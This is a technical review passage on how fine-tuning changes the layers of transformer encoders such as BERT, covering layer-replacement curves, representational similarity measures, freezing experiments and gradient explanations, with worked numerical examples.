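Vision transformers are more similar to BERT than convolutional networks are, because they are transformer encoders that cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two kinds of vision transformer and two convolutional networks on five medical datasets of 3,662 to 327,680 images each. They then reverted one module at a time and measured performance on the test set.

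Vision transformers that started from fully pre-trained weights had few critical layers, and DeiT, the plainer of the two designs, was robust throughout its depth. Critical layers often appeared in the middle of the network when Matsoukas and colleagues kept the pre-trained weights only in the first several blocks and drew the rest at random, matching the mean and variance of the pre-trained weights. These layers tended to lie where the pre-trained blocks met the random ones. This result reflects how training repairs a break in the pre-trained stack, so it gives no reason to expect critical middle layers in a normally fine-tuned encoder. ResNet-50, one of the convolutional networks, was sensitive in its final layers and wherever the image resolution changed.

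Fine-tuning can make important changes even when no single layer is critical. Suppose two layers have each learned to supply the same useful signal. Reverting either one does little harm because the other still supplies it, but reverting both could ruin the model. When layers overlap like this, their one-at-a-time scores add up to less than the total effect. In the invented encoder at the start of this section, the scores add up to more than the total. Restoring each part separately gives 1.3 and 1.2, which sum to 2.5 when the total is only 1.4, because both scores include the interaction. Rewinding doesn't require choosing an order, but it tests each layer only with all the others fine-tuned.

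### Swapping windows and blocks

Restoring several neighbouring layers together reduces the risk that one layer covers for another. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, slid a window up the network and restored the layers inside it. For a window centred on layer ℓ, the score is

ΔL(ℓ) = L(fine-tuned model with layers ℓ−k to ℓ+k restored) − L(fine-tuned model)

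where L is the loss on test data from the fine-tuning task. With k = 2, each window covers five layers. A high score means that the new task depends on what those layers learned.

The critical layers seem to depend more on the model than on what it is learning. Liu and colleagues took five instruction- or chat-tuned models, four from the Llama family and Phi-3-mini, and fine-tuned each for one epoch on five datasets, including arithmetic word problems, yes/no questions and general instructions. For each model, they ranked the layers by score on every dataset and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.61 for Phi-3-mini to 0.87 for one of the two Llama 2 models. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the scores peaked in the middle layers on both of the datasets that the paper shows in detail. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct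 had a quite different curve on one of those datasets.

This fits the similar curves for CoLA and SST-2, but the correlations probably overstate the agreement. Neighbouring windows share four of their five layers, so the scores change smoothly, and a ranking of about 28 positions in a 32-layer model contains far fewer than 28 independent comparisons. The design is also weakest at the ends of the network. The last layer belongs to at most one window, compared with five for a middle layer, so it never gets a score of its own. In a 12-layer encoder, five-layer windows would have only eight positions, each covering 42% of the layers, so three-layer windows would be more sensible.

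Liu and colleagues also found that they could partly predict the critical layers before fine-tuning. In the five chat and instruction models, layers whose hidden states differed most from those of neighbouring layers tended to have the highest scores, and correlations between similarity and score ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. For the original Llama-2-7B, which had no chat training, the correlations were between −0.31 and +0.15. Like that model, BERT before fine-tuning has only been pre-trained, so the prediction may well not carry over to it.

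A window restores pre-trained layers in a fine-tuned model, and the reverse swap puts fine-tuned layers into a pre-trained model. For any block, the reverse swap measures the block's effect alone, while restoring the block measures that effect plus its interactions with the other layers, so the difference between the two would give the size of the interactions. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, swapped layers in both directions on Mistral-7B and on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

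Zhao and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which replacing early or late layers hurts and replacing middle ones sometimes helps a little. For OLMo 2 13B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy changed by −0.001 when they replaced the first 20% of layers, −0.002 for the last 20% and +0.003 for the middle. A change of 0.003 would be three answers on a sample of 1,000 questions, or roughly 42 on the full test of about 14,000. They call the changes marginal and give no confidence intervals. They suggest that the effects are small because the two models represent text so similarly, and they rely on the shape recurring across models and datasets. That pattern may be worth following up, but no one can tell from these three numbers which layers matter.

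A replacement experiment divides the difference between two models among their layers. If fine-tuning leaves a measurement almost unchanged, each layer's share is a ratio of small, noisy numbers. When fine-tuning has barely affected an ability the model already had, a researcher should report only that.

### Why random layer sets matter

A swap may change a model's behaviour because the chosen layers are responsible for that behaviour, or because almost any swap of that size would disturb the model. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) repeated their swaps with randomly chosen layers to test which explanation was right, and learned more from this control than they had planned.

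Researchers studied how a misleading hint, such as a user's remark that "I think the answer is B", affects a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. In two open models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, a final stage of reinforcement learning had increased this effect. To locate the change, they swapped attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws from every other. They recorded the patterns from the versions of each model before and after this stage on the same prompt, then ran each version with the other's patterns in six middle layers. M, the fraction of the difference between the two versions that a swap carries over, was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two swap directions in Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo.

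Gupta and colleagues had decided beforehand that the middle layers should move at least twice as much of the difference as the best random set. Tulu failed this test because random sets that included layer 17 moved between 0.63 and 0.74 of the difference, as much as the six chosen layers. So they tested layer 17 separately.

| Layers with swapped patterns in Tulu | M, later model with earlier patterns | M, earlier model with later patterns |
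|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 17 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 10 to 15 and 17 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

In the first direction, the separate effects of swapping layers 10 to 15 and layer 17 add up to 1.40, but swapping them all together has an effect of only 0.88, an interaction of −0.52. Swapping layer 17 adds only 0.16 once layers 10 to 15 have their new patterns, and swapping those six layers adds 0.20 if layer 17 is swapped first. The most likely explanation is that the two effects overlap. Layer 17 sits above the others and contains an attention head that strongly affects whether the hint wins, so it may pass on much of their effect.

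Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new random sets of layers for each model, leaving out the middle layers, layer 17 and the layers with heads that attend to the hinted answer. None of these sets shifted the result by as much as 0.3 in either direction, so general disturbance is an unlikely explanation for the main result. But this test cannot show that only the excluded layers matter, because the team noticed layer 17's role on the same questions. They also scored the main swaps on just 57 and 54 questions and ran most of the other tests only once.

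An attention pattern depends on the layers below as well as the layer that produces it. Transplanting the later model's layer 10 pattern therefore also carries over some of the effect of its lower layers. Copying weights separates a layer's own contribution from theirs more cleanly, and Gupta and colleagues tried that as well. They copied the pre-trained query and output weights of six relevant attention heads into the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu. The modified model followed misleading hints on 81% to 82% of the test items, compared with 80% before.

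A null result like this means little unless the same procedure can produce an effect somewhere, so they also did the reverse, copying the first 12 of the fine-tuned model's 32 layers into the pre-trained model. In chat format, this raised the share of hints the pre-trained model followed from 21% to 90%, above the fine-tuned model's 80%. Its accuracy without hints rose from 3% to 72%, nearly the fine-tuned model's 74%.

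That last network has fine-tuned layers at the bottom and pre-trained layers at the top, as top-down replacement would produce after 20 steps. It still shows the new behaviour with 20 of its 32 layers restored to their pre-trained weights, so the changes in the lower layers are enough for answering in chat format. This is consistent with the BERT curves, because a model can acquire a new behaviour in its lower layers and lose an old one in its upper layers. But where fine-tuning appears to change the network can depend heavily on what is measured.

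### Controls for an encoder study

Most of these checks take little compute for a model of BERT's size. A bottom-up curve shares its two endpoints with the top-down one, so for 12 layers it adds only 11 measurements, and the two curves together give the interaction term at every cut. If both curves show most of the change in the upper layers, swap order is not a serious problem. If they show it in different layers, the researcher should report the interaction rather than choose the curve that looks clearer.

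The bottom-up curve also tests the fine-tuned last layers on pre-trained states, which the top-down curve does not. After layers 1 to 11 have been restored, any remaining rise in perplexity is damage that the fine-tuned layer 12 can do by itself, apart from any effect of changed embeddings. A middle layer has neighbours on both sides, so it needs two further tests, one with the fine-tuned layer in an otherwise pre-trained encoder and one with the pre-trained layer in an otherwise fine-tuned encoder. Running both tests for all 12 layers adds 20 measurements that neither curve contains.

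Random sets should contain as many layers as the set under test. A 12-layer encoder has only 220 sets of three, so one can run them all and see where layers 10 to 12 rank. But scattered layers create more joins between pre-trained and fine-tuned weights, and the two may not fit at each join. The fine-tuned encoder with the old head has one such join, just below the head. Restoring layers 10 to 12 only moves it down to between layers 9 and 10, whereas restoring layers 5 to 7 leaves three joins. The last layers therefore have an advantage unrelated to how much damage they contain. Comparing them with other blocks of three consecutive layers reduces this problem but does not remove it.

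Repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds shows whether a pattern comes from the task or from one run. In Zhou's experiment with arbitrary codes, the interaction in Llama-3.1-8B was −2.45, −2.50 and +2.91 for three seeds, so a single run could have given either sign. Averaging over several runs, as Mosbach and colleagues did, guards against this. Publishing each run's curve would also help, because an average can hide two groups of runs that change in different places.

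The choice of text and score can matter as much as the seed. Zhou trained an adapter on biomedical text and found an interaction of +0.02 on general prompts and +0.28 on biomedical ones. Scoring only the target token, without subtracting a competitor's score, reduced the effect of the codes in Qwen3-4B from 5.56 logits to 2.15. For an encoder, a sensible set of measurements would be perplexity on Wikipedia, perplexity on unlabelled text from the fine-tuning task, and the share of masked words for which the model ranks the correct word first. A few very bad predictions can't distort this last measure. Running the same hybrids with the task classifier attached would also show how much each restoration reduces performance on the new task.

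## How far each layer moves, measured by similarity and freezing

Every hybrid model joins layers that were never trained together, so a poor fit at the join can look like damage from fine-tuning. Similarity measures avoid this problem by comparing the intact pre-trained and fine-tuned networks. Freezing avoids it too, because the free layers can adapt to the frozen ones during training. Results from both methods mostly match the replacement curves, with the largest changes near the top. But hidden-state distances would tend to peak there even if fine-tuning had changed every layer equally.

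### Comparing hidden states with RSA

It is hard to compare hidden states from two networks number by number, since training may have moved the same information to different coordinates. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from neuroscience, compares the relations between tokens instead. Merchant and colleagues applied it to BERT-base in four steps:

1. Run the same text through the pre-trained and fine-tuned models and pick 5,000 tokens at random.
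2. At one layer of the pre-trained model, compute the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of tokens. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
3. Do the same at that layer of the fine-tuned model.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists, each of which has about 12.5 million entries.

Three tokens form three pairs. Suppose the pairs' cosine similarities are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 before fine-tuning. If they are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 afterwards, the correlation between the two sets of values is 0.996, since all three have risen but the pairs are still ranked in the same order with similar gaps between them. If they are instead 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2 afterwards, the correlation is only 0.04.

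RSA and perplexity can give conflicting results. Applying the same rotation to all of a layer's hidden states leaves every cosine between them unchanged, so RSA would give a perfect 1. But the old MLM head would probably fail on the rotated states, because it depends on information lying along particular directions.

So that the results would not depend on one pre-trained model, Merchant and colleagues pre-trained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on each task, and averaged the scores. On sentences from Wikipedia, the lowest layers hardly changed for any task. The model fine-tuned on MNLI, the entailment task, still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD question-answering model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. The dependency parser began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

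Some of this difference between tasks may come from which hidden states each classifier uses. The MNLI classifier uses only that of the CLS token, while the SQuAD and parsing classifiers use those of all the words. A random sample of tokens contains few CLS tokens, so RSA could miss a large change in the CLS hidden state.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, compared groups of examples instead of single tokens. They fine-tuned BERT-base on four word-level tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, and measured the distance between every pair of label groups, such as nouns and verbs. A task with 40 labels has 780 such distances per layer. The correlation between the distances before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers.

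Zhou and Srikumar call this correlation surprisingly high and conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the arrangement of the labels while pushing the groups apart. That seems fair for the broad layout, but a correlation of 0.5 means that the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones, so the arrangement could still have changed a good deal.

Attention patterns also change most near the top. In *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) compared each head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning the 24-layer BERT-large on sentiment, paraphrase and entailment tasks. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions that is 0 when the two match. Averaged over tokens and heads, the divergence was small in the lower and middle layers and rose sharply in the last ones. The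 hidden states changed across a wider range of layers, including the middle ones.

Merchant and colleagues tested neither of the two tasks in the BERT and RoBERTa replacement experiment. *SliceFine* (2025) covers both, but its method trains only small slices of the weights. As the slices grew, the hidden states for SST-2 and CoLA drifted further from the original, especially in the upper layers, while those for two paraphrase tasks stayed close.

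### Why distance tends to grow with depth

Hao and colleagues consider it reasonable that higher layers show larger distances, because their output has been through more transformations. The residual connections make this easy to see. Leaving LayerNorm aside, layer l computes

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

where f_l is the correction that the layer adds. Let h′ and f′ be the fine-tuned versions and d_l = h′_l − h_l the difference between the two models at layer l. Then

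d_l = d_(l−1) + [f′_l(h′_(l−1)) − f_l(h′_(l−1))] + [f_l(h′_(l−1)) − f_l(h_(l−1))]

The difference at layer l is the sum of the difference carried up from the layer below, the effect of layer l's new weights, and the change in the pre-trained layer's output caused by its altered input. Only the second term measures what fine-tuning did to layer l itself.

Suppose each of 12 layers adds a difference of size 1 through its own weights, and the layers' responses to altered input are negligible. If all the differences point the same way, the total is 1 after the first layer and 12 after the last. If they point in unrelated directions, the total grows with the square root of depth, to about 3.5. Either way, the last layer appears to have changed most, although every layer changed equally.

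Correlation-based measures such as RSA exaggerate the contrast between upper and lower layers. For small changes, the drop in correlation grows roughly with the square of the difference. If the difference is proportional to depth, the drop at layer 3 is about a sixteenth of the drop at layer 12, so the lower layers look almost unchanged.

LayerNorm counteracts the growth because it rescales each sum, which can shrink the difference inherited from lower layers. If every layer kept 80% of the inherited difference and added 1 in the same direction, the total would be 3.4 at layer 5 and only 4.7 at layer 12. Equal changes would therefore produce a curve that rises early and then flattens. The SQuAD model instead stayed close to the original for seven layers and then diverged steeply. Accumulation alone is a poor explanation for that result, unless the upper layers strongly amplify small differences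 from below.

A replacement curve would look different if every layer had changed equally. Suppose fine-tuning raises perplexity from 10 to 40, and each of the 12 layers contributes equally to the increase in log perplexity.

| Layers restored from the top | Perplexity | Share of the damage removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 3 | 28.3 | 25% |
| 6 | 20 | 50% |
| 9 | 14.1 | 75% |
| 12 | 10 | 100% |

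This is a straight line in log perplexity, but the hidden-state distances would still peak at layer 12. Restoring the last layers of BERT and RoBERTa removed the damage, so their curves are evidence of something more than accumulation.

The straight line depends on the damage adding up evenly. If log perplexity rose with the square of the accumulated difference, restoring the top three layers would reduce the difference from 12 to 9 and remove 44% of the damage. Even a replacement curve would then make equal changes look somewhat concentrated at the top. But restoring the bottom three layers first would also remove 44%, so a bottom-up curve would reveal the problem.

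Hao and colleagues came closer to isolating each layer's own contribution by restoring one layer of the fine-tuned BERT-large at a time and measuring how far the final hidden states moved. Restoring any one of layers 0 to 10 had little effect, while restoring a middle or late layer had more. Inherited differences can't explain this, because all the other layers kept their fine-tuned weights. The effects were small throughout, from 0.02 to 0.10 on a measure where 1 would mean no correlation.

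### Differences that any training run would produce

The last layers also differ between fine-tuning runs on the same task. When Hao and colleagues changed only the random seed, attention patterns for MNLI and SST-2 stayed much the same in the lower and middle layers but diverged in the last ones. Some of the last layers' movement during fine-tuning may therefore have little to do with what the task requires.

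Dividing each layer's change by the change that a new seed produces can correct for this. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) did so in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, using 22-layer encoders of the ModernBERT design. They continued pre-training the models on biomedical text rather than fine-tuning them on a labelled task. One model predicted masked words throughout. The other spent most of the run predicting the next token and then returned to masked words.

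They measured the divergence between the two models at each layer with centered kernel alignment (CKA), another measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. They divided it by the divergence between two masked-word models with different seeds. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and close to 1 in the middle and upper layers. Both objectives moved the upper layers far from the starting model, but changing the objective had a larger effect than changing the seed mainly in the lower layers.

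This shows that a plot of raw distances can point to the wrong end of the network. It doesn't show that a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 would give the same result. Next-token prediction trains on every token and on far more text, which may well affect the lower layers more than training a sentence classifier does.

### From a large change to an important one

A distance larger than seed noise still does not show that the change affects behaviour. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 decoder on harmful medical advice and compared it with the original. CKA showed little change in the early layers and clear differences in the last three, the largest in the third-to-last. They write that CKA "provides localization but not causal evidence", so they tested the third-to-last layer directly.

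Replacing the fine-tuned model's hidden states at the third-to-last layer with the original model's during generation raised the share of answers that recommended urgent care by 11.8 percentage points on 93 prompts about medical emergencies. The same replacement at the third layer from the bottom produced no significant recovery.

Because changes accumulate through the layers, this replacement also undoes those made in the layers below. The experiment therefore shows that much of the harmful change is present by that depth, but the layers in between could have produced it.

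*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found a similar mismatch between how much a layer changes and how much it matters. In the four decoders studied, hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The researchers also estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the correct answer. These contributions were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most.

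### How many layers need to change

Freezing experiments measure the importance of layers by performance on the new task. Merchant and colleagues tested how many layers need to change by freezing the embeddings and the bottom k layers of BERT at their pre-trained weights and fine-tuning the rest, for different values of k. They also tested how many layers the task needs at all by removing the upper layers and fine-tuning the shorter network.

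On MNLI, performance did not drop significantly until freezing reached the last two layers. On SQuAD, it fell clearly once three or fewer layers could change, and on parsing it fell with even fewer layers frozen. The RSA results show the same task order. In the truncation experiment, three layers were enough to perform comparably to the full model on MNLI and five on SQuAD, while parsing needed more.

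Together, the two experiments make it hard to assign a task to particular layers. A 12-layer BERT can learn MNLI by changing only its top few layers, yet a network of only the bottom three layers can learn it nearly as well. The upper layers may change in the full model because they are next to the classifier, even though the lower ones could have learned the task.

Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, froze layers of BERT and RoBERTa on a wider range of GLUE tasks and averaged five runs. They concluded that fine-tuning about a quarter of the layers is enough to reach 90% of the full model's quality, with CoLA as an exception. The 90% threshold is lenient, since BERT-base with all 12 layers frozen scored 84.9 on SST-2, 92% of its full score of 92.7.

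A stricter measure is the share of the improvement over the fully frozen encoder that remains when only the top three layers can change. For BERT-base, the scores of Lee and colleagues give these shares:

| Task | No layers frozen | First 9 frozen | All 12 frozen | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2 | 82.0 | 56.4 | 92% |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 | 76% |
| CoLA | 58.3 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 63% |
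| RTE | 67.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 | 48% |

For SST-2 and CoLA, the two tasks in the replacement experiment, the top three layers thus provide most of the improvement, but changes lower down clearly help as well. The top layers' true shares may be lower than these, because Lee and colleagues trained the frozen models with the settings that worked best for full fine-tuning, which may have left the classifier on the fully frozen encoder poorly trained. RoBERTa-base scored exactly 0 on CoLA with its encoder fully frozen. On SST-2, however, the large versions of both models did slightly better with their first 12 to 16 layers frozen than with every layer trained.

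Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, give a finer breakdown for BERT-base on Yelp reviews, another sentiment task. They compared the layers of a fine-tuned model with one another and found that layers 9 to 12 formed a distinct group. To check whether the boundary before layer 9 mattered, they then fine-tuned only some of the layers, along with the classifier.

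| Layers trained | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.87% | 2.13% |
| 8 to 12 | 97.47% | 2.53% |
| 9 to 12 | 97.43% | 2.57% |
| 10 to 12 | 97.19% | 2.81% |
| 11 and 12 | 96.70% | 3.30% |
| 12 only | 93.11% | 6.89% |

Training only layers 9 to 12 scores within half a point of training every layer, although the error rate is still about a fifth higher. Training only layer 12 more than triples the error rate, but training layer 11 as well recovers most of the lost score. Freezing layers 1 to 7 lowers the score by 0.40 points, and freezing layer 8 as well lowers it by only another 0.04, so the lowest layers may together contribute a little.

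Differences this small should be read with caution because Gao and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between runs. Their truncation results suggest the variation can be large. On SST-2, a two-layer network scored 91.86%, while the four-layer and eight-layer networks both scored 90.25%. On Yelp, the first four layers alone reached 97.86%, about the same as all 12.

Freezing experiments show that a model can learn a task without changing certain layers, but not that those layers stay unchanged when they aren't frozen. Ordinary fine-tuning might spread a solution across nine layers when the top three could have learned it alone. Restoring the lower six to their pre-trained weights would then hurt performance, even though freezing them from the start would not have.

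The lower layers sometimes have to change. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 0 to 7 while their encoder was learning to predict the next token, its average score on eight French biomedical tasks fell from 61.6 to 59.3. That is close to the 58.9 scored by the model trained only to predict masked words. Freezing layers 8 to 14 instead lowered the score only to 61.2. They did not test freezing the top seven layers.

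They also copied blocks of layers from the better model into the weaker one after training. On the task with the largest gap between the models, 7.1 points, no block recovered more than 35% of the gap, and copying layers 0 to 7 lowered the score by 0.9 points. This experiment alone would have missed the importance of the low layers. Those layers had to change during training for the model to improve, but their new weights did not help when copied beneath upper layers that had adapted to different ones.

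### Task text and Wikipedia text

The amount of change also depends on the input text. Merchant and colleagues repeated RSA on examples from the fine-tuning tasks that the models had not seen in training. The MNLI and SQuAD models both differed from the original model much more on inputs from their own task than on Wikipedia sentences. The differences were concentrated in the top layers for both kinds of text.

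Input format does not seem to be the main reason. The MNLI and SQuAD inputs had two passages, while the Wikipedia inputs were single sentences, but the trend was similar when Merchant and colleagues used only the first part of each task input. It also made little difference whether the examples came from the training data.

Mosbach and colleagues measured their replacement curves on WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia text. If models fine-tuned on CoLA and SST-2 behave like those fine-tuned on MNLI and SQuAD, their hidden states changed relatively little on this text. The same models might have lost more of their ability to predict masked words in other text, such as film reviews, and comparing CoLA and SST-2 on that text could give a different result.

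It is less clear whether the damage would also appear in different layers. The RSA results suggest that most of it would still be in the top layers, but small changes in lower layers that barely affect predictions on an encyclopedia article could matter more for a film review. Replacement curves on both kinds of text would settle this. Each curve should be compared with the pre-trained model's perplexity on the same text, since film reviews may be harder or easier to predict even before fine-tuning.

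## Why the last hidden layers often change most

The last hidden layers may change most because the training signal enters the encoder at the top, because the new classifier sits on the last layer, or because pre-training shaped that layer for a different task. The old MLM head may also make the changes in these layers look more harmful than they are. These explanations can all be partly true, and most of the experiments show only that the pattern can appear even when one of them doesn't apply.

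### Gradients and normalisation

Merchant and colleagues suggested that the pattern may simply come from optimisation. If gradients shrink as they pass down the network, the layers closest to the loss (the error that training reduces) will change most.

Let g_l be the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at layer l. Leaving LayerNorm aside, the chain rule gives

g_(l−1) = (I + J_l)ᵀ g_l

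where J_l contains the derivatives of layer l's correction with respect to its input, and the identity matrix I comes from the residual connection. The gradient for layer l's own weights is proportional to g_l. Applying the rule from layer 12 down to layer 1 gives

g_1 = (I + J_2)ᵀ (I + J_3)ᵀ … (I + J_12)ᵀ g_12

One term in this product is g_12 itself, so the residual connections carry the signal to the bottom at full strength. Something else must weaken it.

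LayerNorm could weaken the gradient on its way to the lower layers of BERT and RoBERTa. Both models are post-norm, which means they normalise after each residual addition. The gradient therefore passes through every normalisation, and no part of it reaches the bottom unchanged. If it shrank by a net 10% per layer, layer 1 of a 12-layer encoder would receive 31% of the gradient at layer 12. A pre-norm network instead normalises the input to each attention or feed-forward step, without normalising the residual path.

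In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared post-norm and pre-norm transformers at the start of training, when the weights are still random. In their simplified post-norm network, each normalisation multiplies the gradient by about 0.82 and the residual additions only partly offset this, so they expected gradients to shrink towards the input. In pre-norm networks, they expected gradients of similar size at every depth. Their measurements on a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers agreed with both predictions.

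Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, reached a different conclusion about encoders. In untrained 18-layer models, they found vanishing gradients only in post-norm decoders, mostly at the step where the decoder attends to the encoder's output. BERT has no such step. One group measured gradients of weights and the other measured gradients of hidden states, and neither studied a pre-trained model. The position of LayerNorm is therefore weak evidence that BERT's lower layers receive small gradients during fine-tuning.

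In a failed BERT-large run, the gradients in the lower layers almost vanished. Mosbach found that in a successful run they were also small for about the first 70 updates, but then grew and ended nearly 100 times larger. Yet the damage to masked-word prediction was in roughly the same upper layers in both kinds of run.

There is also a problem with inferring weight changes from gradients at all. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT with Adam, an optimiser that changes each weight by

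−α m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant. If every gradient is 100 times smaller, m and √v both shrink by a factor of 100 and the update stays the same. A weight whose gradient is always 0.1 and one whose gradient is always 0.001 both move by about α per update. Liu and colleagues observed this in an 18-layer pre-norm encoder, where updates were similar in size even though the gradients were not.

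Adam does not remove every difference between layers, though. Over 800 updates, roughly the length of the CoLA training, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign moves about 800α at a constant learning rate α. If the sign is random, the weight typically ends up only about 28α from where it started, because most of the steps cancel. Lower layers could therefore move less because their gradients are less consistent in sign. Extremely small gradients can also reduce the update when they are close in size to ε. With ε set to 10⁻⁸, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ per weight produces only half the normal update.

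*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* removes differences in update size altogether. After each update, its equal-step method rescales every layer's weight change to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights and keeps the direction. The study then measures how far the hidden states have moved at seven depths, after rotating them into the best possible alignment, and fits a line. A positive slope means that states nearer the output changed more. These are the slopes for BERT-base:

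| Training objective | Normal updates | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting masked words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| Restoring masked spans of text | 0.234 | 0.239 |
| SimCSE (making two encodings of one sentence more alike than encodings of different sentences) | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| Barlow Twins (making two encodings of one sentence alike while keeping their dimensions uncorrelated) | 0.639 | 0.666 |

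The rise in BERT's profile toward the top layers hardly depends on larger updates there. Equal weight changes can produce a rising profile because differences accumulate up the stack. The experiment does not show that the top layers contributed more than the others. Update size does seem to matter in some networks. In Pythia-160m, a decoder that runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, the slope for next-token prediction fell from 0.131 to zero. The exact ratios are less reliable than the signs, because the normal runs used lower learning rates for lower layers and trained the encoders for three epochs instead of one.

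Normalisation can also give the top layers more influence without affecting gradients. A post-norm encoder adds each sublayer's output to its input and then rescales the sum, which shrinks the contributions of earlier layers. Suppose each output has the same variance as the input it is added to, and the two are uncorrelated. Each normalisation then halves the earlier layers' share of the variance. With two such steps per layer, the last layer of a 12-layer encoder supplies 75% of the variance in the final hidden state, and the top three layers supply 98%. In a pre-norm encoder whose sublayer outputs are equally large, the figures are about 8% and 25%.

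A trained BERT will not match these figures, and the lower layers also influence what the upper ones compute. But in six-layer models, Liu and colleagues found that post-norm layers depend more on their own corrections than pre-norm layers do, both before and after training. Even if every layer's correction changed by the same proportion, the changes near the top could still affect the MLM head most.

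### A classifier that uses one token

In the sentence tasks that Mosbach and colleagues studied, the classifier's input is

z = tanh(Wh + b)

where h is the last hidden state of the first token, and W and b start with random values. No other token's last hidden state affects the loss, so none of them receives any gradient. The other tokens matter in layer 12 only because the first token can attend to them there, and this is its last chance to collect information about the sentence. Fine-tuning therefore has a direct reason to change attention near the top. The need may be greater in RoBERTa, whose pre-training included no sentence-level task.

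To test this, Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA in two ways. One version used CLS-pooling, which gives the classifier only the first token's state, and the other used mean-pooling, which gives it the average over all tokens. They then measured how widely the first token spread its attention, using the entropy

H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + a₂ ln a₂ + … + aₙ ln aₙ)

where a₁ to aₙ are the attention weights on the n tokens. If all the attention goes to one token, H is 0. If it is spread evenly over ten tokens, H is ln 10, or about 2.3.

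Attention entropy rose sharply in the last three layers under CLS-pooling but changed little under mean-pooling, falling slightly in the last layer. Attention can move between words without changing the entropy, so Mosbach and colleagues also compared the attention distributions before and after fine-tuning using earth mover's distance, which measures how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The largest changes were again in layers 11 and 12 under CLS-pooling, and the changes under mean-pooling were much smaller.

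This comparison comes close to a causal test because both versions were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model on the same task and data. If judging acceptability required the first token to attend more widely, the mean-pooled version should have shown the change too, so the difference is most likely due to pooling.

However, the experiment covers only one model and one task, and it measures only the first token's attention. Under mean-pooling, that token is no more important to the classifier than any other, so fine-tuning might have changed attention elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the wider attention harms masked-word prediction. Top-down replacement on both the CLS-pooled and mean-pooled models would help to answer that, but Mosbach and colleagues did not report such a comparison. If CLS-pooling concentrates the damage near the top, the mean-pooled model should recover more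 gradually as its layers are restored.

A new classifier cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT's slopes are positive in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, which used the pre-trained heads or no head at all. The hidden states near the output changed most even when the objective was masked-word prediction, which uses the states at the masked positions rather than the first token's.

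### Top layers specialised for pre-training

The last layers of an encoder pre-trained to predict masked words turn information about the context into a prediction of a particular word. A sentiment classifier has little need for this step, so fine-tuning may change these layers more than the lower ones, whose output is useful for many tasks.

Some of the clearest evidence for such a final stage comes from speech. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, studied wav2vec 2.0, which is pre-trained to pick the true content of a masked stretch of audio over a set of wrong alternatives. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions along which two sets of vectors vary together, to compare each transformer layer with the features entering the first layer. Similarity to the input fell through the first part of the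 network and then rose again, although the last two layers did not fully follow the trend. The upper layers seemed to turn context back into something close to the original sound.

After fine-tuning for speech recognition, this return to the input disappeared. The higher layers changed most, and the top layers of the large model became better at encoding which word was spoken. Pasad and colleagues suspected that the pre-trained top layers were a poor starting point, so they reset some of them to random weights before fine-tuning the 12-layer model. The table gives word error rates with and without the reset.

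| Transcribed speech for training | Top layers reset | Cleaner test speech | Harder test speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 49.0% → 44.1% | 56.7% → 51.8% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 20.3% → 19.8% | 29.8% → 29.3% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11.3% → 10.9% | 20.6% → 19.4% |

With ten minutes of data, random weights clearly outperformed pre-trained weights. With more data, the advantage mostly shrank to about half a percentage point. Pasad and colleagues chose how many layers to reset by testing on separate development data, so the table shows results for the best setting rather than for any given number of layers.

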